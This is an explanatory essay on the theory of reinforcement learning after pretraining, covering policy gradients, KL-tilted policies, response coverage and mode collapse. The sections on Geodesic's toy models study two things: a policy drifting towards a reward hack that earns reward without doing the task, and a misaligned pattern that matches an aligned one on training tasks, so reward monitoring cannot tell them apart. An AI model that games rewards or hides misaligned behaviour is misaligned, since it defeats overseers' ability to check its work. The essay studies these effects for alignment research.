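# Reinforcement learning on pretrained language models: what theory explains and what it does not

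## How does reinforcement learning on a pretrained model differ from the case classical theory studies?

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards for them, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning therefore starts from a network that can already write fluent prose and solve some mathematics problems. Most of the mathematical theory of reinforcement learning concerns a learner that has not been pretrained. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) begins his comparison of the two settings by noting that the standard learner starts with random weights, while the language model starts with pretrained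 ones.

### The training loop and its vocabulary

In each round of training, the model receives a prompt x, such as an arithmetic problem, and generates a complete response y. A reward function assigns the response a number r(x, y). An optimiser then changes the model's weights to make high-reward responses more probable, and the updated model generates the responses in the next round.

Theorists treat the model as a policy, π, which assigns a probability to every possible response to each prompt. The model generates one token at a time, so the probability of response y to prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning, and its policy, π0, is called the pretrained prior. The base model has often already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate given responses.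 SFT requires good responses to imitate, while reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the responses the model produces.

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second network trained on people's comparisons of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check gives the score, typically 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

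The usual update is a policy gradient. In its simplest version, REINFORCE, one sampled response changes the weights θ by

Δθ = α · (r(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

The name is an acronym for these three factors, as Lambert explains. The first, α, is the learning rate, a positive number that sets the size of the step. The second is the reward minus a baseline b(x), usually an average of the rewards expected on that prompt. The third is the direction in weight space that increases the response's log-probability fastest. The product of the three is an update that makes a response more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below, in proportion to the difference.

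A short calculation shows why this raises the average reward. For one prompt, the expected reward is the sum over all responses of π(y | x) · r(x, y). Its gradient is the sum of ∇π · r, and since ∇π = π · ∇log π, that sum equals the average of r · ∇log π over responses drawn from the policy. The gradient can therefore be estimated by sampling, without differentiating the reward, which may be the output of a checking program. The baseline reduces noise but doesn't change the average, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and their gradients therefore sum to 0. Each response is weighted by its current probability, so a response the policy almost never produces contributes almost nothing to the average.

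Two descendants of REINFORCE dominate practice. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adds a second network to estimate the baseline and a clipping rule to limit how far one batch of samples can change the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, omits the second network. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the group's mean reward serves as the baseline. Suppose it gives five answers and one is right. The mean is 0.2, so the right answer gets +0.8 and each wrong one gets −0.2. The standard version then divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, 0.4, giving +2 and −0.5. If all five answers are right or all five are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

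Researchers measure how far training has moved a policy using the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π0(y | x)), in nats, over responses drawn from the new policy π, where π0 is the base model. If a trained model keeps half of the base model's probability mass, in the old proportions, and drops the rest, then every remaining response is twice as likely as before and the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Many recipes subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to keep the model near a reference policy (usually the starting model) and prevent it from producing degenerate text that earns high reward. Lambert notes that many recent recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty.

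Entropy, also in nats, measures how spread out a single policy is. It is zero for a policy that always gives the same response, and ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats per token, for one that chooses each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000.

The last definition measures how good the starting policy is. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define the response coverage of a policy in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* as the average over prompts of 1 / π(Y* | x), where Y* is the set of responses with the highest possible reward. This is the expected number of samples needed to get an optimal response, so a smaller number means better coverage. The average depends mostly on the hard prompts. For example, a model that solves one problem with probability 1/2 and another with probability 1/1000 has a coverage of 501.

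### Why one answer counts as one action

Textbook reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. In each state, the learner takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities it does not know in advance. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) begins by treating text generation as such a process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, an action is choosing the next token, and the transition simply appends that token to the text.

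Most of the classical machinery is then unnecessary. The transition is deterministic and known, so the learner doesn't have to discover how the environment behaves. Only the finished sequence is checked, so there are no intermediate rewards. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context (the prompt), makes one choice (the whole response), receives one reward, and moves on to a new context that doesn't depend on that choice. The version without a context is called a multi-armed bandit, after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts.

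*Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) analyzes training on a single prompt, which is a multi-armed bandit problem where each possible response is an arm. This is easier than the textbook bandit in that the reward has no noise, so a single reward of 1 shows that a response is correct. It is harder because the set of arms is enormous, the arms are correlated, and the base model is a black box. The arms are correlated because all responses depend on the same weights, so a step that makes one response more likely also shifts the probability of similar responses. A companion paper, *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026), builds a training baseline on this reduction to a bandit, with one response per prompt, the raw reward as the learning signal and batches of thirty-two, and then measures what each refinement adds.

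The reduction holds for one-shot answers. It fails when the model talks with a person over many turns or calls outside tools, because the next input depends on what the model did. It also fails when a grader rewards individual steps of a solution. Clay and colleagues point out that a long conversation can involve more than 10,000 token choices, compared with 250 to 3,000 actions in the best-known successes of classical reinforcement learning.

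### What a blank start would cost

Researchers call learning without prior knowledge tabula rasa (blank slate) learning. The learner starts by acting randomly, or by giving every action equal probability, and has to discover by trial which actions lead to reward. Theorists ask how many trials even the best method needs in the worst case.

For a bandit with A arms, the standard algorithm is upper confidence bound, which always pulls the arm whose reward could plausibly be highest given the data so far. An untried arm could have any payout, so the algorithm spends its first A rounds pulling each arm once. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) shows that its expected regret, the reward it loses compared with always playing the best arm, grows over T rounds roughly as √(A·T), and that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case by more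 than logarithmic factors.

If each possible response is an arm, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an answer length of 100 tokens give 50,000^100 arms, or about 8 × 10^469. The algorithm's first phase, which pulls each arm once, would never finish in practice. If exactly one response is correct, a million uniformly random guesses find it with a probability of about 10^−464. Even if many wordings are acceptable and 10^300 responses are correct, the chance per guess is only about 10^−170.

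The number is just as large in the token-by-token view. For decision processes with S states, A actions per state and episodes of H steps, Chen and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is a problem on which its regret over K episodes is at least a constant times the smaller of √(H³SAK) and HK. HK is smaller until K reaches about S × A × H, so until then the learner keeps losing a fixed share of the available reward per episode on that problem. In text, the states are the partial answers. There are 50,000 to the power 99 of them before the last token, so S × A is again 50,000 to the power 100. The theorem does not apply exactly to text, because its hard cases rely on unknown random transitions and text has none, but the bandit count does not depend on such transitions.

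Real runs use far fewer samples than these figures. Lambert reports that the RLVR stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, used about 10,000 prompts. Even at a hundred responses per prompt, that would be a million samples.

The difference lies in the pretrained policy, and Clay and colleagues tested its effect by changing it. They rewarded models for producing a particular fourteen-word film quotation, giving a reward of 1 only if the exact string appeared, minus a penalty for length. Assuming one token per word, a uniform policy over 50,000 tokens would produce the quotation about once in 10^66 tries. Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, already produced it in about 3.5% of its samples, and learned to produce it reliably after forty training steps without visible progress. Training succeeded quickly when the researchers first raised the quotation's probability with supervised fine-tuning.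 After they used fine-tuning to lower the probability to nearly zero, the model never earned a reward and never learned to produce the quotation.

A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, started at about 0.5% and also failed, but this is weaker evidence than the comparison between the raised and lowered versions. A rate of 0.5% still means one success in 200 samples on average, so batch size and length of training must have contributed to the failure along with the prior. The two models also differ in more than their starting probabilities.

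The counting argument rests on two assumptions, and relaxing either one weakens it. One is that the learner must evaluate every response separately, learning nothing about it from similar responses. Theorists have long studied learners that do generalise. In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2026) reports that coming within ε of the best policy takes about SAH³/ε² episodes in the tabular case, and gives a bound of about d³H⁴/ε² for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. The second bound does not depend on the number of states, S. But it requires that linearity, and Steier warns against applying it to the features of an arbitrary deep network. The bound also does not include the learner's starting policy.

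The other assumption is the all-or-nothing reward. If the reward counted how many of the hundred tokens were right, a blank learner could find them one position at a time, in at most 5 million tries. Clay and colleagues find that graded rewards can teach a model behaviour that had negligible probability under the base model. The impossible numbers of tries arise only when the learner starts blank and the reward is a single pass or fail, and RLVR normally keeps the pass-or-fail reward.

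### How the blank slate became the standard case

Assuming that the learner starts with no knowledge suited theory because it gave a clear question with a definite answer. Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound that grows with the number of states times the number of actions, which they described as the first of its kind for episodes of fixed length. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) later proved the main lower bounds using one family of hard problems and one method of proof.

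Experimenters usually trained from scratch too, though the largest projects had stopped doing so. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) collected the exceptions. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to copy human games, then improved by reinforcement learning. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained for ten months while its developers kept changing the code and the network. They transferred the old weights to each new version instead of starting again. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues argued that such reuse deserved to be a research problem in its own right.

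Agarwal and colleagues ran their main experiment on ten Atari games. A teacher agent had trained on 400 million frames of play. A student then got 10 million frames, with access to the teacher for the first 6 million, and with their method it overtook the teacher in 75% of runs. A student without a teacher scored about 0.39 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the teacher scores 1. Agarwal and colleagues were mostly concerned with the cost of computing and who could afford to do such research. The student's prior knowledge also came from an agent that had already practised the same game for reward, whereas a language model acquires its prior by predicting text, without any reward.

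The theory of policy gradients took longer to account for the base model. Huang and colleagues observe that most existing guarantees either require a uniform initial policy or cannot rule out poor performance even when training starts from an excellent base model. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier analyses of what reinforcement learning adds to supervised training for leaving out the base model's role.

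### What is left to explain

A good prior explains why training can work at all, but it does not by itself explain the form the results take. A run can change a model's behaviour a great deal while most of its stored weights look identical before and after. The range of outputs narrows, so repeated samples on one prompt become more alike. Accuracy can also climb steeply with only a handful of training problems, or even one. Practitioners have got used to gains they cannot explain. For example, Lambert says the exact reason reinforcement learning smooths a model's rough edges is not known in the literature.

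After the fact, we can explain almost any success by saying that the base model already had the ability, and almost any failure by saying that it lacked it. A stricter standard is that a theory of training should use facts about the base model alone to predict a quantity before anyone measures it, such as the entropy after a given number of steps or the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) derives the number of rounds for a simplified learner, and *Primitives and Paths* (2026) gives its aim in its subtitle as predicting what post-training can do from what the base model already has.

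Huang and colleagues show that if we draw N responses from the base model, without any training, and keep the best, the chance of missing an optimal response is at most the response coverage divided by N. A model with a coverage of 500 therefore fails on at most 1% of prompts when N is 50,000. The bound assumes that every sample comes from the same distribution, but in reinforcement learning each update changes the distribution that the next samples come from.

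## What does the simplest model of reward reweighting a prior predict?

The simplest model of this training ignores the network and treats the policy as a list of responses with their probabilities. The base model supplies the starting probabilities, and training raises some and lowers others according to reward. One formula for this reweighting gives the best policy under a KL penalty, and another gives the path of a policy gradient without a penalty. Both usually predict that the same responses gain probability, but they differ greatly on how quickly a rare response becomes common and on what happens to responses that earn equal rewards.

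### The best policy under a KL penalty

Consider a single prompt, and write π(y) for the probability of response y. The penalised objective is

F(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

where the sum runs over all responses and β is the price, in units of reward, of moving one nat away from the base model. Huang and colleagues analyse the same objective, with 1/η in place of β. The policy that maximises it is the tilted distribution

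π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To prove this, take the logarithm of the formula for π* and rearrange it to get r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β · log Z. Putting this in place of r(y) in the objective cancels every π0 and leaves

F(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so F is largest when π = π*.

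Under the tilt, the probability ratio of two responses with rewards r and r′ is their ratio in the base model multiplied by exp((r − r′)/β). If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) rise by exactly 1/β from any starting point. At β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, so a success rate of 1% rises to 99.6% and a rate of one in a million rises to 2.2%. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, and a response with zero probability under the base model stays at zero.

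As β shrinks towards zero, the tilted distribution approaches the base model restricted to its correct answers. Its KL divergence from the base model is then log(1/p0) nats, where p0 is the base model's success rate. That is 4.6 nats if p0 is 1% and 13.8 nats if p0 is one in a million.

Emanuel Todorov used the formula in the 2000s for control problems in which the penalty for steering a system is the KL divergence between its steered and unsteered behaviour. In 2017, Jaques and colleagues applied this KL control to neural sequence models. They trained a network that had already learned to write melodies on a reward, with a penalty for departing from the original network.

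Korbak and colleagues argued in 2022 that the penalised objective is better understood as Bayesian inference. The base model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) acts as the likelihood of the evidence that y is a good response, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Training minimises the KL divergence to that posterior, as the last line of the proof shows. Without the penalty, there is no such posterior, every policy that produces only top-reward responses is equally good, and the base model affects the result only through the path training takes.

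### The path of the plain gradient

To get a path, we need to say how the policy depends on adjustable numbers. The simplest choice is a softmax, which gives each action i on a fixed list its own number θ_i, called a logit, and sets π_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ exp(θ_j). Raising θ_i by a small amount raises π_i at the rate π_i(1 − π_i) and lowers every other π_j at the rate π_i · π_j. Adding up the effects on the expected reward gives the gradient, and following it in very small steps gives

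dθ_i/dt = π_i · (r_i − r̄)

where r̄ is the policy's current average reward and time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. An action's logit changes in proportion to how much better than average the action is, and also in proportion to how often the policy already samples it.

The factor π_i is the only difference between this path and the tilt. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) compares the plain gradient with the natural gradient, which measures a step by how far the distribution moves instead of how far the logits move. The natural gradient cancels π_i and leaves dθ_i/dt = r_i. After time t each logit has grown by t · r_i, so the policy is proportional to π0 · exp(t · r), which is the tilted distribution with β = 1/t. The policy is therefore a tilted distribution throughout training, and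 training longer has the same effect as lowering the penalty. The resulting equation for the probabilities is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a type's share of the population grows in proportion to its fitness advantage.

The plain gradient can also include a KL penalty, which replaces each reward r_i with r_i − β · log(π_i/π0_i). The logits stop moving when this quantity is the same for every action, which happens at the tilted distribution. So in the softmax model with a penalty, the plain gradient and the natural gradient lead to the same distribution. But a real run may stop long before it gets there, and many recent recipes have no penalty, so the path often matters more than the endpoint.

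### Starting from 1% and from one in a million

The difference in speed is easiest to see with two actions, one correct with reward 1 and one wrong with reward 0. Let p be the probability of the correct one. The average reward is then p, so the correct logit rises at the rate p(1 − p) and the wrong one falls at the same rate. The log-odds rise at 2p(1 − p). If R is the initial odds against success, (1 − p0)/p0, integrating this gives the time to reach 50%:

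T = log R + (R − 1/R)/2

Starting from a 1% chance of success, R is 99 and T is about 54. Starting from one in a million, R is 999,999 and T is about 500,000. Along the tilt, the log-odds rise at a constant rate of 1, so only the first term remains and the times are 4.6 and 13.8. The one-in-a-million start therefore takes roughly 10,000 times as long as the 1% start under the plain gradient, but three times as long along the tilt.

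Under the plain gradient, the climb from 1% to 50% takes 54 units of time, of which nearly 26 are spent going from 1% to 2% and fewer than 7 going from 10% to 50%. The equation therefore produces a flat reward curve followed by a sudden rise, without any change in the learning process. Clay and colleagues saw a curve like this when they trained Qwen2-7B to produce a film quotation. The predicted curve also flattens at the top, since the climb from 50% to 99% takes another 54 units.

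Two other updates are less sensitive than the plain gradient to a low starting probability. The first is GRPO's, which divides by the standard deviation of the reward. For a pass-or-fail reward this is √(p(1 − p)), and the time becomes √R − 1/√R. The second maximises the logarithm of p instead of p, which divides the gradient by p.

| Update | Time to 50% from 1% | Time to 50% from one in a million |
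|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient of expected reward | 54 | 500,000 |
| Same, divided by the standard deviation | 9.8 | 1,000 |
| Gradient of log p | 2.8 | 7.4 |
| Tilt, with log-odds rising at rate 1 | 4.6 | 13.8 |

A unit of time depends on the learning rate, so the comparison between the two columns matters more than the comparison between rows.

Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, prove a general form of this contrast for any differentiable model trained on a single example under gradient flow. Let s be the gradient of log p with respect to the weights. Then p grows at the rate p² · ‖s‖² when the model is trained on expected reward, and at the rate p · ‖s‖² when it is trained on log-likelihood. If the length of s stays bounded, escaping from a low p0 takes at least on the order of 1/p0 on expected reward. On log-likelihood it takes on the order of log(1/p0),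 provided that s also does not become too small. For each example, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only by the factor 1/p. A higher learning rate cannot substitute for that factor, because it scales the steps on easy and hard examples equally.

The faster objective divides by p, so it gives the most weight to examples where the model assigns the recorded answer the lowest probability, including mislabeled examples. Lin and Ie therefore divide by p raised to a power between 0 and 1. On three question-answering datasets, their method with a power of 0.75 improved a base model that almost never succeeded at first, while GRPO failed to make progress. Their method measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer after each sampled chain of reasoning, so it provides a training signal even when no sampled answer is right. But this requires the text of the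 correct answer instead of a checker.

An ordinary RLVR run has no such signal, which limits how literally we can take the tilt's 13.8 units. Raising a response's logit at the tilt's rate requires its reward, and if the response has a probability of one in a million, the learner will typically draw about a million samples before the first success. The GRPO row has the same limitation. With eight answers per prompt, only about one group in 125,000 contains a success, and the other groups produce no update. When success is this rare, a group with one success has the same standard deviation however small p is, so dividing by it no longer compensates for the low probability.

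### Two behaviours with the same reward

The factor π_i also matters when two behaviours earn the same reward. In 2026, Geodesic, a research group that looks for starting points for reinforcement learning that are good for AI alignment, built a toy model of this case. The policy is a softmax over three actions. Actions a and b earn the same reward, and action c earns less. The exact rewards do not matter, because adding a constant to all of them leaves their differences unchanged, and scaling them only changes the effective learning rate.

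In Geodesic's simulations with the full gradient, whichever of a and b started out more likely came to dominate. The proof is short. The logarithm of the ratio π_a/π_b equals θ_a − θ_b. Since a and b have the same reward r, the gradient equation gives

d(θ_a − θ_b)/dt = (π_a − π_b) · (r − r̄)

The average reward r̄ is always below r, because c keeps some probability at every finite time. Both factors are therefore positive whenever a is ahead, and the gap widens. So if a starts out ahead, it stays ahead, and the ratio grows for as long as training continues.

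Barzdukas and colleagues proved the same result earlier, using a method that also shows how large the effect is. They track the reciprocals v_i = exp(−θ_i), which change at the rate −(r_i − r̄)/Σ exp(θ_j). That rate is the same for any two actions with equal rewards, so the difference v_b − v_a stays constant. As both reciprocals fall, this difference grows relative to v_a, so the ratio π_a/π_b = v_b/v_a rises.

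Suppose a base model gives solution method A 2% of its probability, an equally good method B 1%, and failure the other 97%. Under the plain gradient, A is six times as common as B by the time half of all attempts succeed, and about fifty times as common when 99% succeed. Under the tilted distribution, A stays exactly twice as common as B at every success rate. The two formulas therefore predict different amounts of variety among correct answers, and the loss of that variety is one part of the measured loss of entropy.

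The proof by Barzdukas and colleagues does not determine whether the less common method, b, keeps a positive share of the probability in the end. In this softmax model, method a eventually takes all the probability. The changes in the logits sum to zero, because Σ π_i(r_i − r̄) = 0, so the product of all the reciprocals stays constant. Barzdukas and colleagues show that the reciprocal grows without limit for every action below the top reward, which includes failure. The product v_a · v_b must therefore shrink to zero. Because the difference v_b − v_a stays fixed, v_a goes to zero and v_b does not.

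*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) also traces collapse to the probability that multiplies each reward in the expected return, and proposes scaling by the inverse probability to remove that factor. In its idealised analysis, the log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes in proportion to the difference in their rewards. The tilt follows the same rule, which leaves equally rewarded outcomes in their old proportions. If one of two equally rewarded outcomes starts out more probable, its lead grows only when the factor π_i stays in the equation.

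### What finite samples add

A training run estimates the gradient from a limited number of responses. Geodesic simulates this with a leave-one-out update, which subtracts the mean of the other rewards in the group from each sampled reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that this differs from subtracting the mean of the whole group only by a constant factor, which can be included in the learning rate. The simulated update is therefore equivalent to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, as long as each batch is used for only one step.

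In the sampled version, the fraction of samples that are action i replaces π_i. Suppose actions a and b both succeed and are equally likely, and a group of eight samples contains two of a, one of b and five failures. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the group mean is 3/8. The logit of a rises by the learning rate times 2/8 × 5/8, or about 0.16 times the learning rate, and the logit of b rises by half as much. Action a is now more likely than b to appear in the next group, only because it was sampled more often by chance.

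Geodesic started twenty runs from a point where a and b were equal. The full gradient would have kept them equal, but the sampled runs drifted apart, some towards a and others towards b. They spread more widely with small batches and a high learning rate than with large batches and a low one. If language models behave the same way, two runs from one base model could end with different habits, and a single run would not show how strongly the base model favoured either habit.

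### When the less rewarded behaviour wins first

Geodesic next gives the two successful behaviours different rewards. A faithful attempt, which does the task properly, succeeds on 80% of tasks, so its average reward is 0.8. A hack, which obtains the reward without doing the task, always works, so its reward is 1. The third action has a lower reward than either.

If failure earns 0 and almost every attempt fails at first, the average reward is close to zero. The faithful logit then grows at about 0.8 · π_f and the hacking logit at about π_h, where π_f and π_h are the probabilities of a faithful solution and a hack. The faithful logit therefore grows faster whenever faithful solutions are more than 1.25 times as common as hacks. In Geodesic's simulations, the policy learned to hack when the two were equally likely at the start, but it learned the faithful solution first when hacking started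 out rare enough.

The faithful solution does not keep its lead. Once it dominates, the average reward is about 0.8, so faithful attempts no longer have an advantage, while a hack still earns 0.2 more than average. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that continuous gradient flow always converges to the highest-reward actions. They again use the reciprocals of the probabilities, showing that a worse action's reciprocal grows without limit relative to a best action's, which forces the worse action's probability to zero.

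Reaching that end can take a very long time. Suppose hacks make up 0.1% of attempts when the faithful solution has taken over. The reward difference is now only 0.2, which slows learning, and the two-action formula gives about 2,500 time units before hacks make up half of attempts. An update along the tilt would need about 35. A developer who stopped the run at 500 units would see a model that solves tasks faithfully, and might conclude that training had settled on that behavior. Huang and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can take an exponentially long detour of this kind.

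A KL penalty affects which policy is optimal, as well as how fast training approaches it. Suppose the base model produces faithful solutions a thousand times as often as hacks, but hacks earn 0.2 more reward on average. If we treat each behaviour as one action with its average reward, the optimal policy at a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1 multiplies the relative odds of hacking by e^2, so faithful solutions remain about 135 times as common as hacks. At β = 0.01 the factor is e^20, and hacks outnumber faithful solutions by nearly 500,000 to one.

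Sampling makes the faithful solution less reliable. Geodesic found that, from some starting points, the full gradient led to the faithful solution within the length of the run, but some sampled runs produced a hack early and learned to hack instead. A low initial probability of hacking is therefore weaker protection than the deterministic equation suggests.

### Different reasons for the same answer

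A reward function usually scores only what the model does, not why it does it. To represent this, Geodesic replaces the list of actions with a list of latent "cognitive patterns", meaning competing motives or ways of thinking. Each pattern has its own probabilities of completing or failing the task. The policy is a weighted mixture of the patterns, and training adjusts only the mixture weights.

The model has three patterns. The ineffective pattern usually fails. The aligned pattern usually succeeds, both on the training tasks and on tasks unlike them. The misaligned pattern acts exactly like the aligned one on the training tasks but usually fails on the other tasks. A pattern's expected reward is its success rate on the training tasks, so the aligned and misaligned patterns have the same expected reward. If we replace r_i with these expected rewards, the patterns' weights follow the same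 equation as the weights of the three actions earlier, so the proof about growing ratios still applies.

Geodesic ran the model three times with the same initial success rate but different initial splits between the aligned and misaligned patterns. The runs had identical curves on the training tasks, so monitoring the training reward could not have distinguished them. Only the run that started with more of the aligned pattern generalised well to the other tasks.

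The conclusion depends on the update rule. Under the natural gradient, the aligned and misaligned patterns would keep their initial ratio, so a model that started at 60:40 would end at 60:40. Under the plain gradient, the same model would end almost entirely on the majority pattern, which is better than keeping the ratio if that pattern is aligned and worse if it is misaligned. The conclusion also depends on the two patterns acting identically on every training task, since even a small difference in reward eventually outweighs the initial lead. Geodesic presents these models as aids to intuition and does not claim they show that the same effects occur in language models.

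### The Alice and Bob experiment

Barzdukas and colleagues tested a version of the mixture idea on real networks by building the mixture themselves. They put a label, A or B, in front of each multiple-choice science question and wrote answers for two characters. Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, and Bob does the reverse. Every answer begins with the character's name.

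The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on 1,500 such transcripts made from 375 questions. The model learned to answer as Alice and as Bob about half the time each. The researchers then applied GRPO to 480 questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B, although the questions under the two labels were the same. When GRPO used label B instead, the model came to answer as Bob, and the accuracies were reversed.

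The results fit a change in the mixture's weights better than a change in skill. The original Gemma model scored 65% on these questions, so the trained model had gained no knowledge of science on label A. If Alice's share doubles from a half to one, accuracy on label A should double too. It rose by less in the main results, which used temperature-zero decoding. This always picks the most likely token and so exaggerates small imbalances in the starting mixture. In preliminary runs with ordinary sampling, accuracy doubled from 30% to 60%.

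The effect survived several changes to the design. With Gemma 3 27B, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on the trained label and fell from 44% to zero on the other. Another version had no labels, and one character specialised in science questions while the other specialised in reading comprehension. Training on reading comprehension raised accuracy on those questions from 17% to 34% and lowered accuracy on science from 37% to zero. In a third version, the characters had no names and differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. Rewarding correct answers on label B, where only the Chinese reasoner had learned to answer, raised the share of Chinese reasoning on label A from 40% to 95% and lowered accuracy on label A from 55% to 11%.

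In a larger version, Barzdukas and colleagues trained a model on twenty characters whose behavior partly overlapped. Each character answered questions under three of six labels and refused them under the other three. The researchers then rewarded correct answers under labels A, D and F. Nine characters answered under two of those labels, and only one answered under all three. That character's share rose to nearly 100%, as the theorem about the highest reward predicts, and accuracy under the other three labels fell to zero.

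One of the experiments also gives weak evidence that the ratio between two equally rewarded characters grows during training rather than staying constant. The researchers mixed three characters in proportions of 80, 15 and 5. The first answered questions dated up to 2024, the second up to 2025 and the third up to 2026. Reinforcement learning on questions from 2025 gives the second and third the same reward. If they had kept their ratio of three to one, the second's share could have reached at most 75%, but it reached 81%. The evidence is weak because the model may not have learned the 15:5 proportions exactly, and because the evaluation decoded at temperature zero, which inflates the share of the most likely character.

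### Where the simple models stop

The tilted distribution, applied to each prompt separately, does not predict the main result of the Alice and Bob experiment. No training question carried label B, so no response to a label-B prompt earned a reward, and the formula leaves the base probabilities on those prompts unchanged. But accuracy on them fell to zero, because the network used the same weights to choose a character under both labels. The mixture model reproduces this only because it assumes that one set of mixture weights serves every prompt. The experiment shows that a network can behave this way after suitable fine-tuning. It does not show that ordinary pretrained models consist of a few such characters, and Barzdukas and colleagues describe their models as simple, artificial constructions.

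The plain gradient also works on long answers only if responses share weights. If a language model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, it produces that exact response about once in 38,000 samples. If each update affected only the sampled response, training would almost never get to reinforce the same response twice. The equation describes training sensibly only if each "action" is a whole class of responses, such as all solutions by one method, and reinforcing one member makes the others more likely. The equation does not specify these classes. We choose them, and a different grouping gives different starting probabilities and therefore different predictions.

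Because the list is fixed, training can also only redistribute probability among Alice, Bob and refusal. It cannot make a character better at science or add a new one. In a real network, an update may change how a method works as well as how often the model uses it. Geodesic adds that its results depend on the softmax form, and asks whether training could settle permanently on a worse behaviour if the policy were parameterised differently.

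Finally, both formulas concern a single task. *Physics of RL*, a related toy model of how reward-seeking might emerge, includes many training environments with different initial propensities and assumes that learning transfers between two environments according to how similar they are. Practice in one environment can then make a behaviour common in another where it was rare, which the single-task equation does not allow.

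Geodesic proposes an experiment that would directly test whether initial leads grow. Researchers would fine-tune copies of a model to show a habit that does not affect the reward, such as calling software bugs "goblins", with each copy showing it in a different fraction of its responses. They would then train every copy on the same task. The tilt is the better description if each copy's final fraction matches its initial one, and the plain gradient is better if small majorities become near-certainties.

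## When does a good starting model make learning efficient?

Best-of-N sampling can get good answers from a base model without any training. It draws N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. If each response has a 1-in-6 chance of being optimal, the probability that 20 samples all miss is (5/6)^20, or about 2.6%. Huang and colleagues prove that the standard policy gradient can take exponentially longer than best-of-N sampling, because training changes the distribution it samples from. This is true even though a training run starts from the same model and can draw the same samples.

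### The cost of sampling without training

The general bound on the failure rate of best-of-N, response coverage divided by N, is conservative. In the example above, the coverage is 6, so the bound allows a failure rate of 30%. The bound is closer to the true rate when prompts differ in difficulty. The earlier model with one easy and one hard problem has a coverage of 501, so with 1,000 samples per problem the bound is 50%, while the true failure rate is 18%.

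Best-of-N needs N samples and the reward function every time someone uses the model, whereas training happens once and leaves a model that answers well on the first try. Huang and colleagues call a training algorithm coverage-preserving if it gets within ε of the best possible average reward using a number of samples and gradient steps that grows at most polynomially in the base model's coverage, 1/ε and the complexity of the policy class. They note that supervised fine-tuning on the base model's own responses, filtered by reward, already has a comparable guarantee on the number of samples.

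Choosing cleverly which responses to score cannot remove the dependence on coverage. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025), as Huang and colleagues summarise it, studies learning with a KL penalty and counts how often the algorithm samples from the model separately from how often it asks for a reward. In their summary, the number of samples has a lower bound that depends on coverage.

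### Where good coverage comes from

Pretraining does not aim at coverage. It minimises cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to its training text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask why this should produce a model that often generates correct answers. They use a more detailed measure, the coverage profile, which compares a pretrained model π̂ with a target distribution π:

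Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = the probability, for y drawn from π, that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

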